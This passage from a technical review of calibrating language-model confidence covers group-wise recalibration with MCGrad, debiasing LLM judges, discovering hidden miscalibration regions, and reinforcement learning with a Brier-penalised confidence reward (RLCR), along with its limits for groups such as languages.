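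Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% of them and ECE for 86.0%. These results cover Meta's prediction models in general, so they show that the method works at scale but not how well it would correct a chatbot's confidence in its answers.

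*A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies MCGrad to language models that choose the better of two answers. These judges can favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or an answer from a model in their own family. The researchers treated each bias as miscalibration in a group of comparisons. They gave MCGrad the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differed, then fitted the correction to people's preferences.

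Across five datasets, this typically reduced the largest calibration error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from four other approaches, including ones designed for a particular bias, were 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Giving MCGrad each comparison's group membership reduced the errors further, by about a third on average for length.

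The correction learns from human preferences, so it can reproduce any bias in them. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* also warns that lower calibration error does not guarantee fairness, especially for groups that are missing from the marked data or that the numerical summary does not capture.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for miscalibrated regions without a list of groups or features. They subtract the model's confidence from the outcome for each marked answer, then train a small network to place questions with similar errors close together on a map. Averaging the errors of neighbouring questions shows where the model is overconfident or underconfident. A penalty prevents the network from placing each question by itself, because the averages would then only reproduce chance errors.

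The experiments covered 12 models without instruction tuning on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, smooth ECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two regions (overconfident or underconfident) than overall. In those 18 combinations, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often worsened it for questions that had been well calibrated. Correcting each question by its local error reduced the errors in both kinds of region without this side effect. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the same map defined the regions and supplied the correction. The map also doesn't show why the model is miscalibrated in a region, so someone still has to check whether the questions there have anything in common.

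### Training a model to state better confidences

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models often get 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives them no reason to report their uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. Their method, RLCR, uses this reward:

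reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The average reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

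Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss can also favor wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would score zero.

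Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In the table, the last column gives the average ECE on six other tests:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
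| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to predict confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates RLCR's benefit. Giving every answer from the ordinarily trained model a confidence of 0.63 would bring its ECE close to zero and its Brier score to 0.233. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is modestly better. RLCR's clearer advantage is that its confidences help separate right answers from wrong ones. No recalibration of the ordinarily trained model's confidences could achieve this, because their AUROC is 0.50.

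RLCR did less well in mathematics. Its ECE of 0.10 matched the separate confidence model's, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78. Its responses were also longer, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, they averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Leaving out the analysis cut this to 113 tokens but raised the ECE to 0.09. On unfamiliar tests, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier score in the reward and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

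### What trained confidence measures

A model can learn to report how strongly it favors an answer without learning how likely the answer is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten fairly small open-weight models. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the correct option. They used science, medical and arithmetic questions and left some topics out of training.

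Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation on the held-out topics averaged 0.73. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, since the confidence after training came from an added output instead of the model's words.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. They calculated consistency as one minus normalised entropy. On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with the probability of the correct option (0.81). Its confidence was therefore much too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

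On arithmetic, the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with the probability of the correct option. The held-out questions were very similar to the training questions, so the model may have learned which kinds of sum it usually gets right. On science and medical questions, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed consistency instead.

Two other results support similarity to the training data as the explanation, rather than arithmetic being easier to judge than medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency even when they were tested on arithmetic. Confidence was also closer to consistency on questions that were less like the training data. Yax and colleagues conclude that such training may not teach models to recognise the mistakes they make confidently.

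This matters for groups because training questions may cover some groups much better than others. A model trained mostly in English could learn where it tends to be wrong in English, but its confidence in Swahili might reflect only how consistent its answers are. Yax and colleagues did not test this, and Damani and colleagues compared results by dataset, not by users' language or the people described.

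The group corrections for language models have similar limits. Their groups were mostly topics, kinds of reasoning or features of the answers being judged. The best direct evidence for languages comes from the corrections described earlier, including Grimbly's separate Platt scaling for each language and the method that combines a model's earlier layers. To correct confidence for groups defined by patients' sexual orientation, religion or age, a developer would need to collect marked answers for each group and test the correction on new answers before relying on it.
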